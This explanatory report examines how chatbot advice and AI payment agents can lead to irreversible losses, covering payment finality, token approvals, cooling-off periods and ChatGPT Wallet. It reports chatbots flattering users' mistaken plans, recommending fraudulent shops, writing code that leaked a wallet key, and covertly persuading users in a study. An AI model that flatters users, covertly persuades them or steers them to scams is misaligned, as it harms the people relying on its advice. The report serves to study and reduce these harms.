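# AI advice, irreversible payments and cooling-off periods

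## How payments become final, and what a cooling-off period changes

A cooling-off period is a set time in which a person can cancel a transaction without giving a reason. Consumer laws have long required one for doorstep sales, insurance policies and online purchases, so that buyers who were pressured or could not inspect the goods can reconsider. The idea now comes up with AI too, because people ask chatbots what to buy, where to invest and how to move money, and AI agents (systems that can act as well as answer) can place the order or send the payment themselves. If the advice was bad and nobody can recall the payment, the loss is permanent. A compulsory wait might prevent some of these losses, but it would slow every payment it covers.

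Such a loss happens in four steps: the AI's advice, the person's decision, the payment instruction and the final payment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to put $5,000 of savings, and it recommends a crypto lending platform. The person decides to follow the advice, then instructs a bank or a wallet to send the money. The payment becomes final some time later, when the rules of the system carrying the money no longer allow anyone to undo the transfer. That point is called finality, and the system, whether a card network, a bank-transfer system or a blockchain, is called a payment rail.

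How many of these steps a person still takes depends on the software. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains, sort the agents by what the user hands over. A conversational agent answers questions, so the person still decides and gives the instruction. An instruction-following agent builds a transaction from a command such as "swap 1 ETH for USDC". A goal-directed agent gets only an aim, such as the best return on some savings, and works out and carries out the steps itself over days or weeks. With a goal-directed agent, advice, decision and instruction can all happen inside one program within seconds, and a wait before the payment becomes final may be the only time a person could still step in.

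### Who can undo a payment, and until when

| Payment rail | Who can undo a payment | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, through the card network's dispute process | Usually up to 120 days, longer for some undelivered goods |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender's bank; once the money has left, usually only with the help of the recipient's bank | Until the bank accepts or processes the order; afterwards only on limited grounds, such as an error or fraud |
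| Instant bank transfer | Nobody on the sender's side; the recipient's bank may send the money back if asked | A few seconds |
| Withdrawal from a crypto exchange | The exchange | Until it releases the transfer to the blockchain |
| On-chain transfer | Nobody, apart from rare interventions by a token's issuer or the operators of the chain | From under a second to about an hour, depending on the chain |

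Card payments are the easiest to reverse because of the chargeback, a reversal made through the card network's dispute process. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, the bank files a dispute under one of the network's listed reasons, and the merchant can contest it. In most situations, a Visa cardholder has at most 120 days to dispute a payment, and the merchant must respond within 30 days at each phase, according to the *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a firm that sells dispute services to merchants. The 120 days can start later than the day of payment. Under Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice from around 2021, if a merchant went bankrupt before delivering, the 120 days ran from the last date the customer expected to receive the goods, but ended no later than 540 days after the transaction.

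But a chargeback needs a reason from the list, which includes fraud and non-delivery but not regret. If someone buys bitcoin with a card and then sends it to a fraudster, a claim of non-delivery fails because the exchange delivered the bitcoin. The card's protection covers only the purchase from the exchange, and the later transfer to the fraudster has no protection of its own.

A sender has few ways to reverse an ordinary bank transfer. European Union law generally bars a payer from revoking an order once the bank has received it, though a payer can cancel a future-dated order until the end of the business day before its date. In the United States, the rules of the batch system that handles most such transfers give the sending side five banking days to reverse certain errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong payee, but not a change of mind. After those five days, the sender's bank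 can only request the money back, and the outcome depends on whether the recipient agrees and whether the money is still in the account.

Instant transfers shrink even this margin. FedNow, the US central bank's instant system, runs day and night, and recipients have full access to the money immediately, as the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) describe. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* tells customers that such payments are "final and irrevocable" and that there is no guarantee of getting the money back after a wrong account number. FedNow does have a message with which a bank can request a return. But the return itself is a fresh payment order in the opposite direction, which the receiving side has to send. The original payment stands. (A bank may also have to compensate a defrauded customer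 out of its own funds; that shifts the loss and leaves the payment where it was.)

A crypto exchange is a company that trades crypto and holds it for customers, so a customer's balance is an entry in its books and a withdrawal is a request to the exchange. Staff can stop the withdrawal for any reason until the exchange signs the transfer and releases it to the blockchain. After that, they can't stop or reverse it.

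The difference arises because a bank checks who is asking for a payment, while a blockchain checks only a digital signature, which anyone with the account's secret key can make. An agent that holds the key can therefore do everything the owner can. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls signing power a bearer asset because, like cash, it belongs in practice to whoever holds it, and no institution can revoke it afterwards.

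### Finality on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. They group transactions into blocks and attach each block to the previous one. Sometimes two blocks attach to the same predecessor, either because the first was slow to reach other computers or because someone is attacking the chain. The network then has to settle on one branch, and transactions that appear only on the other are no longer part of the ledger. Finality is the point at which a transaction can no longer be removed in this way, or its removal has become too unlikely to worry about.

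Finality on Bitcoin is always a matter of probability. Miners compete to add blocks, one every ten minutes on average, and everyone follows the longest chain. Each block added on top of a transaction counts as one more confirmation and makes a reversal less likely, but never impossible. The usual rule of thumb is to treat a payment as final after six confirmations, which takes about an hour.

How well that rule works depends on the risk being guarded against. Hicks, Oglio and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Bitcoin?*, studied accidental forks, using the last 1,000 blocks and a range of network delays. They treat a payment as final once the probability of reversal falls below what the recipient would tolerate for that sum, and they base the tolerance on a standard psychological model of loss aversion. With their parameters, the tolerated probability for a payment of v dollars is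 one half raised to the power v^0.88. A $1 payment may have a 50% chance of being reversed, while a $100 payment needs about six blocks when messages take one second to spread. This is weak support for the old rule because the formula is far stricter than any shopkeeper needs. At $100, it requires the chance of reversal to be below roughly one in 200 quadrillion. If accidental forks were the only risk, one or two confirmations would be enough for most purposes.

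An attacker can deliberately reverse their own payment by secretly mining a branch that leaves it out, then publishing that branch once it is longer than the public chain. In *Security, Latency, and Throughput of Proof-of-Work Nakamoto Consensus*, Cao and Guo (2023) calculated how many confirmations keep a block safe with 99.9% probability, assuming Bitcoin's pace and a delay of up to ten seconds for a block to spread. Against an attacker with 10% of the mining power, the number is between 6 and 8. At 30% it is between 32 and 39, which takes five to six and a half hours, and at 40% it is between 122 and 156, which takes roughly a day. Waiting helps only while 1/a > Δ + 1/h, where a and h are the blocks per second that the attacker and the honest miners produce and Δ is the delay. With these figures, no number of confirmations makes a payment safe once the attacker has more than about 49.8%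 of the mining power.

The largest mining pool in Hicks and colleagues' sample produced 299 of the 1,000 blocks, so the 30% case is plausible in theory. But a pool is a group of separate miners who can leave it, and exchanges seem not to expect such an attack. Gemini's *How long until my crypto deposit reaches my account* lists three confirmations for bitcoin deposits, which take about 30 minutes. Kraken's *Cryptocurrency deposit processing times* lists four, which take about 40 minutes.

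Payments on Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs programs as well as handling payments, become final at a definite point. Validators, who lock up ether that they can lose for cheating, vote on checkpoints in the chain. Finality takes two rounds of voting, and each round needs the votes of validators holding two-thirds of the staked ether. A round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, so the minimum is 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to speed this up, calculates that an average transaction takes 960 seconds, or 16 minutes, because it also waits half a round for the next checkpoint. If attackers hold less than a third of the staked ether, nobody can undo a final block. If they hold more and finalise two conflicting histories, they lose at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million ETH.

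Software using a newer rule can determine within about 13 seconds that a block will very probably stay in the chain, but without those guarantees. Edgington gives 2027 as a stretch goal for the first redesign of finality. Glamsterdam, an upgrade due before that redesign, still had no date for the main network when EconoTimes published *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) on 27 November.

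Solana is much faster. On 21 October 2026 it switched to a new voting protocol, Alpenglow, designed to cut finality from about 12.8 seconds to between 100 and 150 milliseconds, according to Chainstack, a company that provides access to blockchain networks. Validators now send their votes directly to one another. A block becomes final when validators with 80% of the stake take part in a single round of voting, or 60% in each of two rounds. This speed reduces the safety margin, because the design withstands hostile validators with up to 20% of the stake, compared with a third on Ethereum. The millisecond figures are design targets for validators that receive the votes directly. Other services may receive the result one block later, which adds about a fifth of a second.

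The waits of an hour on Bitcoin and 16 minutes on Ethereum protect the recipient against a payment that disappears. They are not cooling-off periods, because the sender gets no right to cancel while they run. A sender on either network can try to replace a transfer with a second one that pays a higher fee, but only until a block includes the first, which on Ethereum often takes a few seconds. Faster finality therefore makes little difference to an ordinary payer who has second thoughts, because they could hardly have used the longer wait to cancel. But it does remove any hope that a slow payment system will leave time to notice a mistake.

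### Smart contracts and token approvals

So far, each payment has consisted of one instruction and one transfer, but smart contracts don't require this one-to-one match. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. Most tokens on Ethereum are themselves smart contracts. Each contract holds a table of who owns how much, and a transfer is a change to that table.

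The common standard for such tokens, ERC-20, offers two ways to spend. The owner can send tokens directly. Or the owner can sign a token approval, which permits another address, usually that of a smart contract, to take tokens up to some limit. Trading and lending services depend on approvals, since a program cannot collect a deposit without one. The process has two stages:

1. The owner signs the approval, and the token contract records the permitted spender and the limit. No tokens move.
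2. At any later time the spender calls the token contract and takes tokens up to the limit. The owner signs nothing at this stage and receives no request.

Approvals under the standard have no expiry date, and many services ask for an unlimited amount so that the customer need not sign again. Suppose someone with $200 in a dollar token gives a dubious investment site unlimited approval. Three weeks later they move $20,000 into the same wallet, and the site's operator takes all of it without needing another signature. The owner could have prevented the theft by revoking the approval (setting its limit to zero), but only if they knew it existed. Each approval covers a single token, so an owner who holds several kinds loses only those they have approved, though fraudulent sites tend to ask for the valuable ones first. Some tokens also accept an approval as a signed message that the spender keeps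 and submits later, in which case it does not appear on the blockchain until the day of the theft.

A wallet that delays every outgoing transfer by 24 hours does nothing against a spender who already holds an approval, because that spender can move the tokens without a new instruction from the wallet. The cooling-off period has to apply to the approval itself. People who would be cautious about a large amount also can't rely on that instinct when they sign an approval, because they won't see one.

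### How far "irreversible" holds

Algithami's survey describes blockchain transactions as irreversible and final, unlike ordinary web requests. The payer cannot reverse a transaction, but the description is overstated if it means that no one can.

The clearest exception is stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, typically one dollar each. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, control blocklists in their token contracts that stop listed addresses from moving the issuer's tokens. Freezing tokens doesn't return them to the victim, but Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer and no blocklist.

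Validators can also act together to block transfers. In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who decide which transactions enter the chain, froze about $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's addresses. The attacker had already moved the rest, some $60 million, to Ethereum, which Sui's validators don't control. A vote weighted by stake then approved a software change that moved the frozen assets without the attacker's signature. Sui is among the fastest chains (Gemini lists its deposits at about one second), so the original transfers were final long before the freeze, which worked by blocking the attacker's next transfer.

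The most famous intervention took place on Ethereum in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and in June an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million at the time. The stolen ether went into a copy of the fund whose code barred withdrawals for several weeks. Ethereum's community debated what to do during that time, and in July most of it adopted a new version of the software, a hard fork, that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could collect refunds. A minority kept running the old rules, under which the attacker kept the money, and that chain survives as Ethereum Classic.

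Edgington writes that Ethereum has never rewritten its history by social consensus. Taken literally, this is compatible with the fork, because every old block remained in place, including those that recorded the theft, and the new software overrode balances only from a certain block onward. The fork still effectively refunded the investors, thanks to an accidental execution delay. Without the lock on withdrawals, the attacker could have spent or scattered the ether before anyone agreed on what to do.

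These interventions offer little hope to the person with $5,000 on a bad lending platform. Each one depended on someone with special powers choosing to use them while the assets were still within reach, usually after a large and public theft. In most crypto fraud, victims recover only a small part of what they lose. From here on, "irreversible" means that the payer cannot reverse the payment, even if an issuer or a group of validators might be able to.

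### What a cooling-off period changes

The term covers two quite different arrangements, and much confusion about crypto comes from running them together.

An execution delay is a wait between the instruction to pay and the payment, during which the payer can cancel before the payment becomes final. If the person who followed the chatbot's tip cancels ten hours into a 24-hour delay, the $5,000 never leaves the account, even if the platform's owners are dishonest, insolvent or unknown. The delay requires someone or something that can hold back the instruction, and a bank or an exchange can do this for its customers. In a wallet that a person controls alone, a smart contract can do it with a timelock, a rule that stops an action from taking effect until a set time has passed. The payer also has to know that the payment is pending. If an agent gave the instruction and nobody tells its owner,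 the payment goes out when the 24 hours end.

A right of withdrawal is a legal right to undo a contract within a set time after it was made. The seller must refund the buyer with a new payment. The original payment, which may have been final for days, is not reversed. This works even on a blockchain if the seller can be reached, since a shop that took bitcoin can send back bitcoin or dollars. If the money went to an anonymous address, the buyer has no identifiable seller to hold to that duty. The right is therefore strongest against established companies and nearly worthless against fraudsters, who cause the losses that people most want to undo.

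Banks and exchanges already use payment holds, which resemble execution delays but stop only particular payments that look suspicious or risky to the provider. The provider may ask questions about a held payment or refuse to make it, whereas an execution delay applies to every payment within its scope and leaves the choice to the payer. Holds inconvenience far fewer people, but they miss whatever the provider fails to notice. A payment made on an AI's advice can be hard to notice because the real customer intends to make it and sends it from their usual device.

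A confirmation is a request that a person approve a particular payment before it is made. (Bitcoin's "confirmations" are something different.) When an agent has handled every other step, a confirmation brings a person back into the process, and that person can catch a wrong amount or an unfamiliar payee. But it doesn't require any delay, so someone who trusts the advice can tap "approve" within a second of reading the request, knowing no more than they did when they asked the chatbot.

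## How chatbot advice leads people to bad payments

Before a user pays, a chatbot may give a wrong answer about a financial product, link to a fraudulent shop, write code that sends a secret to a thief, or encourage a plan the user already favours. Researchers have measured how often chatbots make most of these mistakes, but they know much less about how often people then pay. A wait before payment helps only if the person might discover the mistake in that time, and the chance of that varies a lot with the kind of mistake.

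### Wrong answers about money

In September 2026 Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, published a test of 18 AI models on 121 financial questions. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that about 57% of the answers were wrong or incomplete, rising to 88% on complex questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score.

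The 57% figure combines false answers with incomplete ones, and an omission can be trivial or very expensive. It is also an average over many models, including small, cheap ones such as Haiku, so it doesn't give the error rate of the best model available today. Saturn has an interest in free chatbots doing badly, because its customers compete with them for clients.

The British consumer organisation Which? ran a smaller test in 2026 and explained its marking in more detail. Its researchers put 15 common questions, chosen from search trends, to the free versions of five tools. They scored each answer out of 20 on each of accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, with 67% of the available points, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, with 58%. These percentages are shares of the available points, not of answers that were correct.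 Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search switched on gave different results.

The tools did best on questions with a settled answer that is easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth. They did worse when the answer had changed recently or depended on where the person lived. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists. Experts interviewed for *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) similarly said that chatbots often get the fundamentals right but are less reliable on nuanced questions.

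Few of these errors would lead straight to an irreversible payment. A wrong tax rate produces a bill or a penalty, and someone who picks a poor savings account can usually move the money later. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT described a product that doesn't exist. Nobody can pay into it, but someone searching for it might find a fraudster who claims to offer it. Wrong answers that make a risky product sound safe are more dangerous, because the person may then send a large sum in one go. Neither test had a separate score for such answers.

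A second opinion from another chatbot helps a little. Peat's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Georgia and the University of Rome compared seven chatbots and found their financial advice inconsistent. The recommendations also varied with the user's race or gender, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026). Someone who gets different answers from two chatbots learns that one of them may be wrong, but still has to find out which.

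### Links to fraudulent shops

Fake shops lead more directly to a bad payment, because the chatbot's answer links to the page where the person pays. The largest count comes from Podqi, an American company that tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026. For each of 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, it asked all three chatbots where to buy the brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. The two rounds of questions produced 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026).

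A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. The chatbot recommended shopping at the site in 57% of those cases, listed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in only 9%. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. Overall, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky site. In one of them, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the streetwear brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were genuine.

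Podqi has a commercial interest in a frightening number, because it sells software that finds counterfeit listings and fake websites and automates the work of getting them removed. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* describes the software. The study also defined "risky" broadly, covering shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains. Nobody is being robbed through an abandoned domain, though a fraudster could buy it later. Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, was milder in comments to The Verge, which reported the study. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his advice that people should check a shop's web address before they enter card details, wherever they found the link.

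The overall rate also depends on the questions Podqi chose. Questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, sometimes because the chatbot invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. The rate for well-known brands was about half that for small ones. The overall share fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, both in September, so any single figure goes out of date quickly.

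Netcraft, a security company that also sells takedowns, got a much lower number in June 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 50. The number is lower because Netcraft asked about very large brands and counted only links to sites that attackers control, leaving out the counterfeits and dead domains. But a single bad link can do more damage when the question is about a bank. In one case the first link in Copilot's answer led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page, and anyone who typed a password there would have given a thief access to their account.

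Both companies wrote their own questions, and neither followed real shoppers. Their figures therefore measure how often a bad link appears, not how many people click on it or pay.

#### The Russell & Bromley copies

One British case shows how such a link gets into an answer. Russell & Bromley, a shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 21 January 2026. The clothing chain Next bought the brand, and the official website disappeared. People kept searching for it, and fraudsters built copies with names such as "russellandbromleylondon" and discounts of up to 80%.

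The Guardian reported in June that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, had asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) says the answer listed products, prices and links to sources, and that some of the links led to fake copies of the retailer's website. Ask Silver found fake websites for the home furnishings chain Dunelm in the same way. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the sites took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. OpenAI removed the sites from its search index after learning about them.

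The administration began in January and the answer cited the links as sources, so ChatGPT probably found the copies through a live web search and treated them as genuine. This explanation is simpler than Ask Silver's suggestion that fraudsters may have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT by planting pages for it to learn from. In an experiment that supports the simpler explanation, the marketing agency Fractl put a made-up company into simulated search results beside five real competitors. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Only the newest model in the test, Claude Fable 5, consistently left the company out and explained that it could not verify it.

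At least one person is known to have paid a fake shop that ChatGPT recommended. In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, technology journalist Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and a pair of shorts from what looked like a well-known brand's own site. The items were 50% off, which she thought was a good price but not a suspicious one. Nothing arrived, and the real company told her it had no record of the order. She noticed that the site had no contact page only when she went back to it for a phone number.

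She discovered the fraud when the parcel failed to arrive, long after a one-day execution delay would have ended. The delay would have helped only if she had used the day to check the shop's address. For purchases like hers, the payment method matters more than the delay, because a chargeback can recover a card payment for goods that never arrive. However, TechSpot notes that fraudulent shops often ask for bank transfers. If an AI agent does the shopping, there may be nobody to notice a missing contact page.

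### Code that sends a secret key to a thief

In November 2024 a crypto trader asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a particular token on pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana blockchain. The first two versions were harmless. One was for the wrong blockchain, and the other was too general to be useful. The trader then specified that the program had to buy through pump.fun. The site offered no official connection for outside programs, but fraudsters had set up a fake one, which ChatGPT used in its third version. That code sent the wallet's private key, the secret that authorises every payment, to the fraudsters' server.

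The program didn't run at first. The user corrected it with ChatGPT over several rounds, each a chance to notice the problem, and then ran the final version. Within 30 minutes the thief had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. The user had connected their main wallet and later blamed haste, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*.

An ordinary cooling-off period, usually justified as a guard against haste, would not have helped here, because the thief made the transfers, not the user. The thief used a valid key on a different computer, so a delay in the user's wallet app would not have applied. Only a rule enforced on the blockchain itself could have delayed the transfers.

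Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, set out to learn whether the case was a freak. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The audit ran in stages:

1. They took two industry blocklists with about 307,000 entries and kept the 28,570 pages that were still online and readable.
2. A language model read each page and wrote coding requests that a developer might plausibly make and that the page would seem to answer.
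3. Four models released in 2024 or soon after (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote programs in response to some 265,000 of these requests.
4. Three commercial detectors checked every web address in the programs. One alarm was enough to count a program as malicious.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address, ranging from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code. None of the requests tried to trick a model into misbehaving. But every request was based on a known scam page, so the average applies to topics that fraudsters have already targeted. The rate for ordinary programming requests must be far lower.

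The researchers then kept 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious programs, checked by hand that the requests read like normal developer requests, and gave them to seven models from 2025.

| Model | Malicious programs, as a share of all requests | Requests blocked by the model's filter | Malicious programs, as a share of completed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
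| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Chen and colleagues call this a stress test and warn against reading the rates as everyday risk. The comparison between models is more useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first largely because it refused two requests in five, and among programs that the models completed, its lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant. All seven models are at least a generation old, and the audit doesn't show how their successors would do. It does show that the 2024 case was not a one-off. The models also produced 62 scam sites that were missing from the blocklists. MetaMask, the maker of a popular crypto wallet, has since added them to its own blocklist.

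### Agreement with a plan the user already favours

Sometimes the bad idea is the user's own and the chatbot goes along with it, which researchers call sycophancy. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* gives a small example from an earlier Which? test of six AI tools on 40 consumer questions. The testers asked ChatGPT how to invest their "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free savings account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000. Following that advice could have broken the tax rules.

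Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users said they had done about 50% more often than human respondents did. In experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. The scenarios were mostly personal conflicts, so the 50% figure doesn't carry over to investments, but people probably prefer flattery there too. That preference gives companies a commercial reason to leave some flattery in their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

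A compulsory wait may not protect someone who is making a bad investment on a chatbot's advice. Given a day to reconsider, they may spend part of it asking the same chatbot whether the investment is sound, and come back more certain than before. The wait helps if they use it to consult another source, such as a relative, a regulator's warning list or a bank employee.

### How far people follow the advice

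Surveys find that a large minority of people act on chatbot advice. The price-comparison service Uswitch surveyed British adults in the summer of 2026, and Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that 43% had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, most often health, money or career. Of those, 48% trusted the advice at least as much as a friend's or relative's. Among all adults, 18% had acted on such advice without a second opinion, and among the youngest adults 40% had.

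Nearly a quarter of users (23%) said that wrong advice had caused them a real problem, and a quarter of that group reported a financial loss. Uswitch estimates that just over 5 million people were harmed, which would mean about 1.3 million had a financial loss. However, "loss" could cover a poor choice of energy tariff as well as stolen savings, and the survey did not include amounts. People are also bad at tracing a loss to a single cause. Uswitch itself makes money when people compare prices on its site rather than in a chatbot.

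People often ask chatbots about money. In Lloyds Bank research from late 2025, cited by Which?, 37% of AI users said they used it for investment research and recommendations. That figure doesn't measure how many followed the recommendations.

Experiments can get closer, because they record what people would have done without the advice. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT as a Financial Advisor*, gave participants a savings dilemma, asked for a first answer, showed them advice from GPT and let them revise. They measured reliance as the weight of advice:

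weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.65, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who first wanted to set aside $1,000 and was advised to set aside $2,000 would typically end at about $1,650. People who rated their own financial knowledge as low moved further toward the advice. Participants also guessed that GPT would score 79% on a financial literacy test, but the two versions tested scored 58% and 67%. Models have improved a lot since then, so people may now overestimate them less. The dilemma was also hypothetical, so participants weren't risking their own savings.

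An older experiment points the other way. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The Relative Influence of Advice from Human Experts and Statistical Methods on Forecast Adjustments*, asked people to forecast share prices and then gave everyone the same advice. Half believed it came from a human expert and half from a statistical method. Those who believed it came from the expert moved their forecasts much further towards the advice. A chatbot is a computer program that talks like an expert, so it isn't obvious which reaction it gets. The GPT result suggests that people respond to it more as they would to an expert, but the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different tasks and were 14 years apart.

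### Persuasion and payment

All of this concerns advice that people asked for, but a chatbot can also try to persuade them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

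The effect seems to depend on the chatbot arguing openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. If financial decisions work the same way, a chatbot with a slight hidden bias towards a product is less of a worry than one that openly makes a single good sales pitch.

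That is a big assumption, because changing an opinion costs no money and bank staff don't check it. Someone who moves 21 points towards a policy has not shown that they would pay $50 for it, let alone move $5,000 to a lending platform. Opinion studies can compare techniques and show that a conversation changes what people say they believe, but they can't show how the effect shrinks as the sum grows, or how many people agree with a recommendation but drop out before entering an account number. How long the effect lasts also matters, because a cooling-off period can only take advantage of persuasion that wears off.

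The donations are better evidence because people gave real money. They show that an AI can affect the decision to pay as well as the opinion behind it. But a donor expects nothing back and usually gives a sum they can spare, while an investor risks savings in the hope of a profit and has more reason to check before paying. Greed and fear of missing out could make an investor easier to persuade than a donor, but caution about a large sum could make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' result doesn't show which is the case.

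Most chatbots aren't designed to sell a particular product, but some of their answers already include advertising. When Which? asked Copilot for tips on selling a home quickly, the answer included a paid link to a company that buys houses for cash, often below market price.

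## How AI agents are allowed to pay, and where the checks fail

People who follow a chatbot's advice still have to make the payment themselves, whereas an AI agent can pay for them. Companies that build payment systems for agents therefore have to decide what an agent may do without the person's approval. A typical purchase starts with the person's instruction and a mandate, which records the limits within which the agent may spend. The agent then chooses what to buy, sometimes asks for confirmation, pays with a credential such as a card number, and leaves a record that may matter in a dispute.

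### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets dots, the company's always-on personal agents, pay online. At launch, only adults in the US with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible card could use it.

Suppose one of them asks a dot for running shoes under $120, and the dot finds a pair and fills a basket. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes what happens next:

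1. The user sees the items, the total and the card that will pay, which they added to the wallet earlier.
2. The user approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy.
3. The card network issues a payment token, which stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date.
4. The shop takes the payment through the token. Neither the shop nor the agent ever sees the real card details.

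In ChatGPT Wallet, the mandate covers a single purchase, and the user grants it and confirms the payment in the same tap. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase. Hiding the card number from the agent means the agent can't leak it, even if an outsider tricks it into trying. The security check shows that the phone's owner approved the purchase, but not that the shop is genuine. Amanda Caswell, the journalist who lost $150 to a fake shop that ChatGPT recommended, would probably have approved the purchase, because the items and the total were what she expected.

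She would still have had her card's protection, since wallet purchases keep the usual rights in eligible disputes. But if the dot picks the wrong shoes and the user approves them without looking closely, the user may have no valid reason for a chargeback, and the record counts against them because it shows they approved that exact pair.

OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, categories or time periods, instead of approving each one, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). It had already taken a step toward this in June, in an agreement with Visa. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that buy computing power or other services on their own within a user's limits. With delegated spending, steps 1 and 2 happen once, when the user sets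 the limits. A limit of $300 a month for groceries would cap the loss at $300 a month, but nobody would check the individual purchases.

Some businesses refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and that the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan block them too. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline genuine purchases by agents. A bank that sees automated clicks from an unfamiliar computer can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's.

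### What a signed mandate proves

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs its own evidence that a person authorised it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025 and revised in April 2026, provides that evidence through signed mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses a Checkout Mandate to prove to the shop that the person authorised the purchase, and a Payment Mandate to prove to the payment companies that the person authorised the payment.

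AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the sequence for a purchase with the person present, which in outline is:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. The screen shows the purchase to the person, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both mandates.
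4. The company that holds the person's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token.
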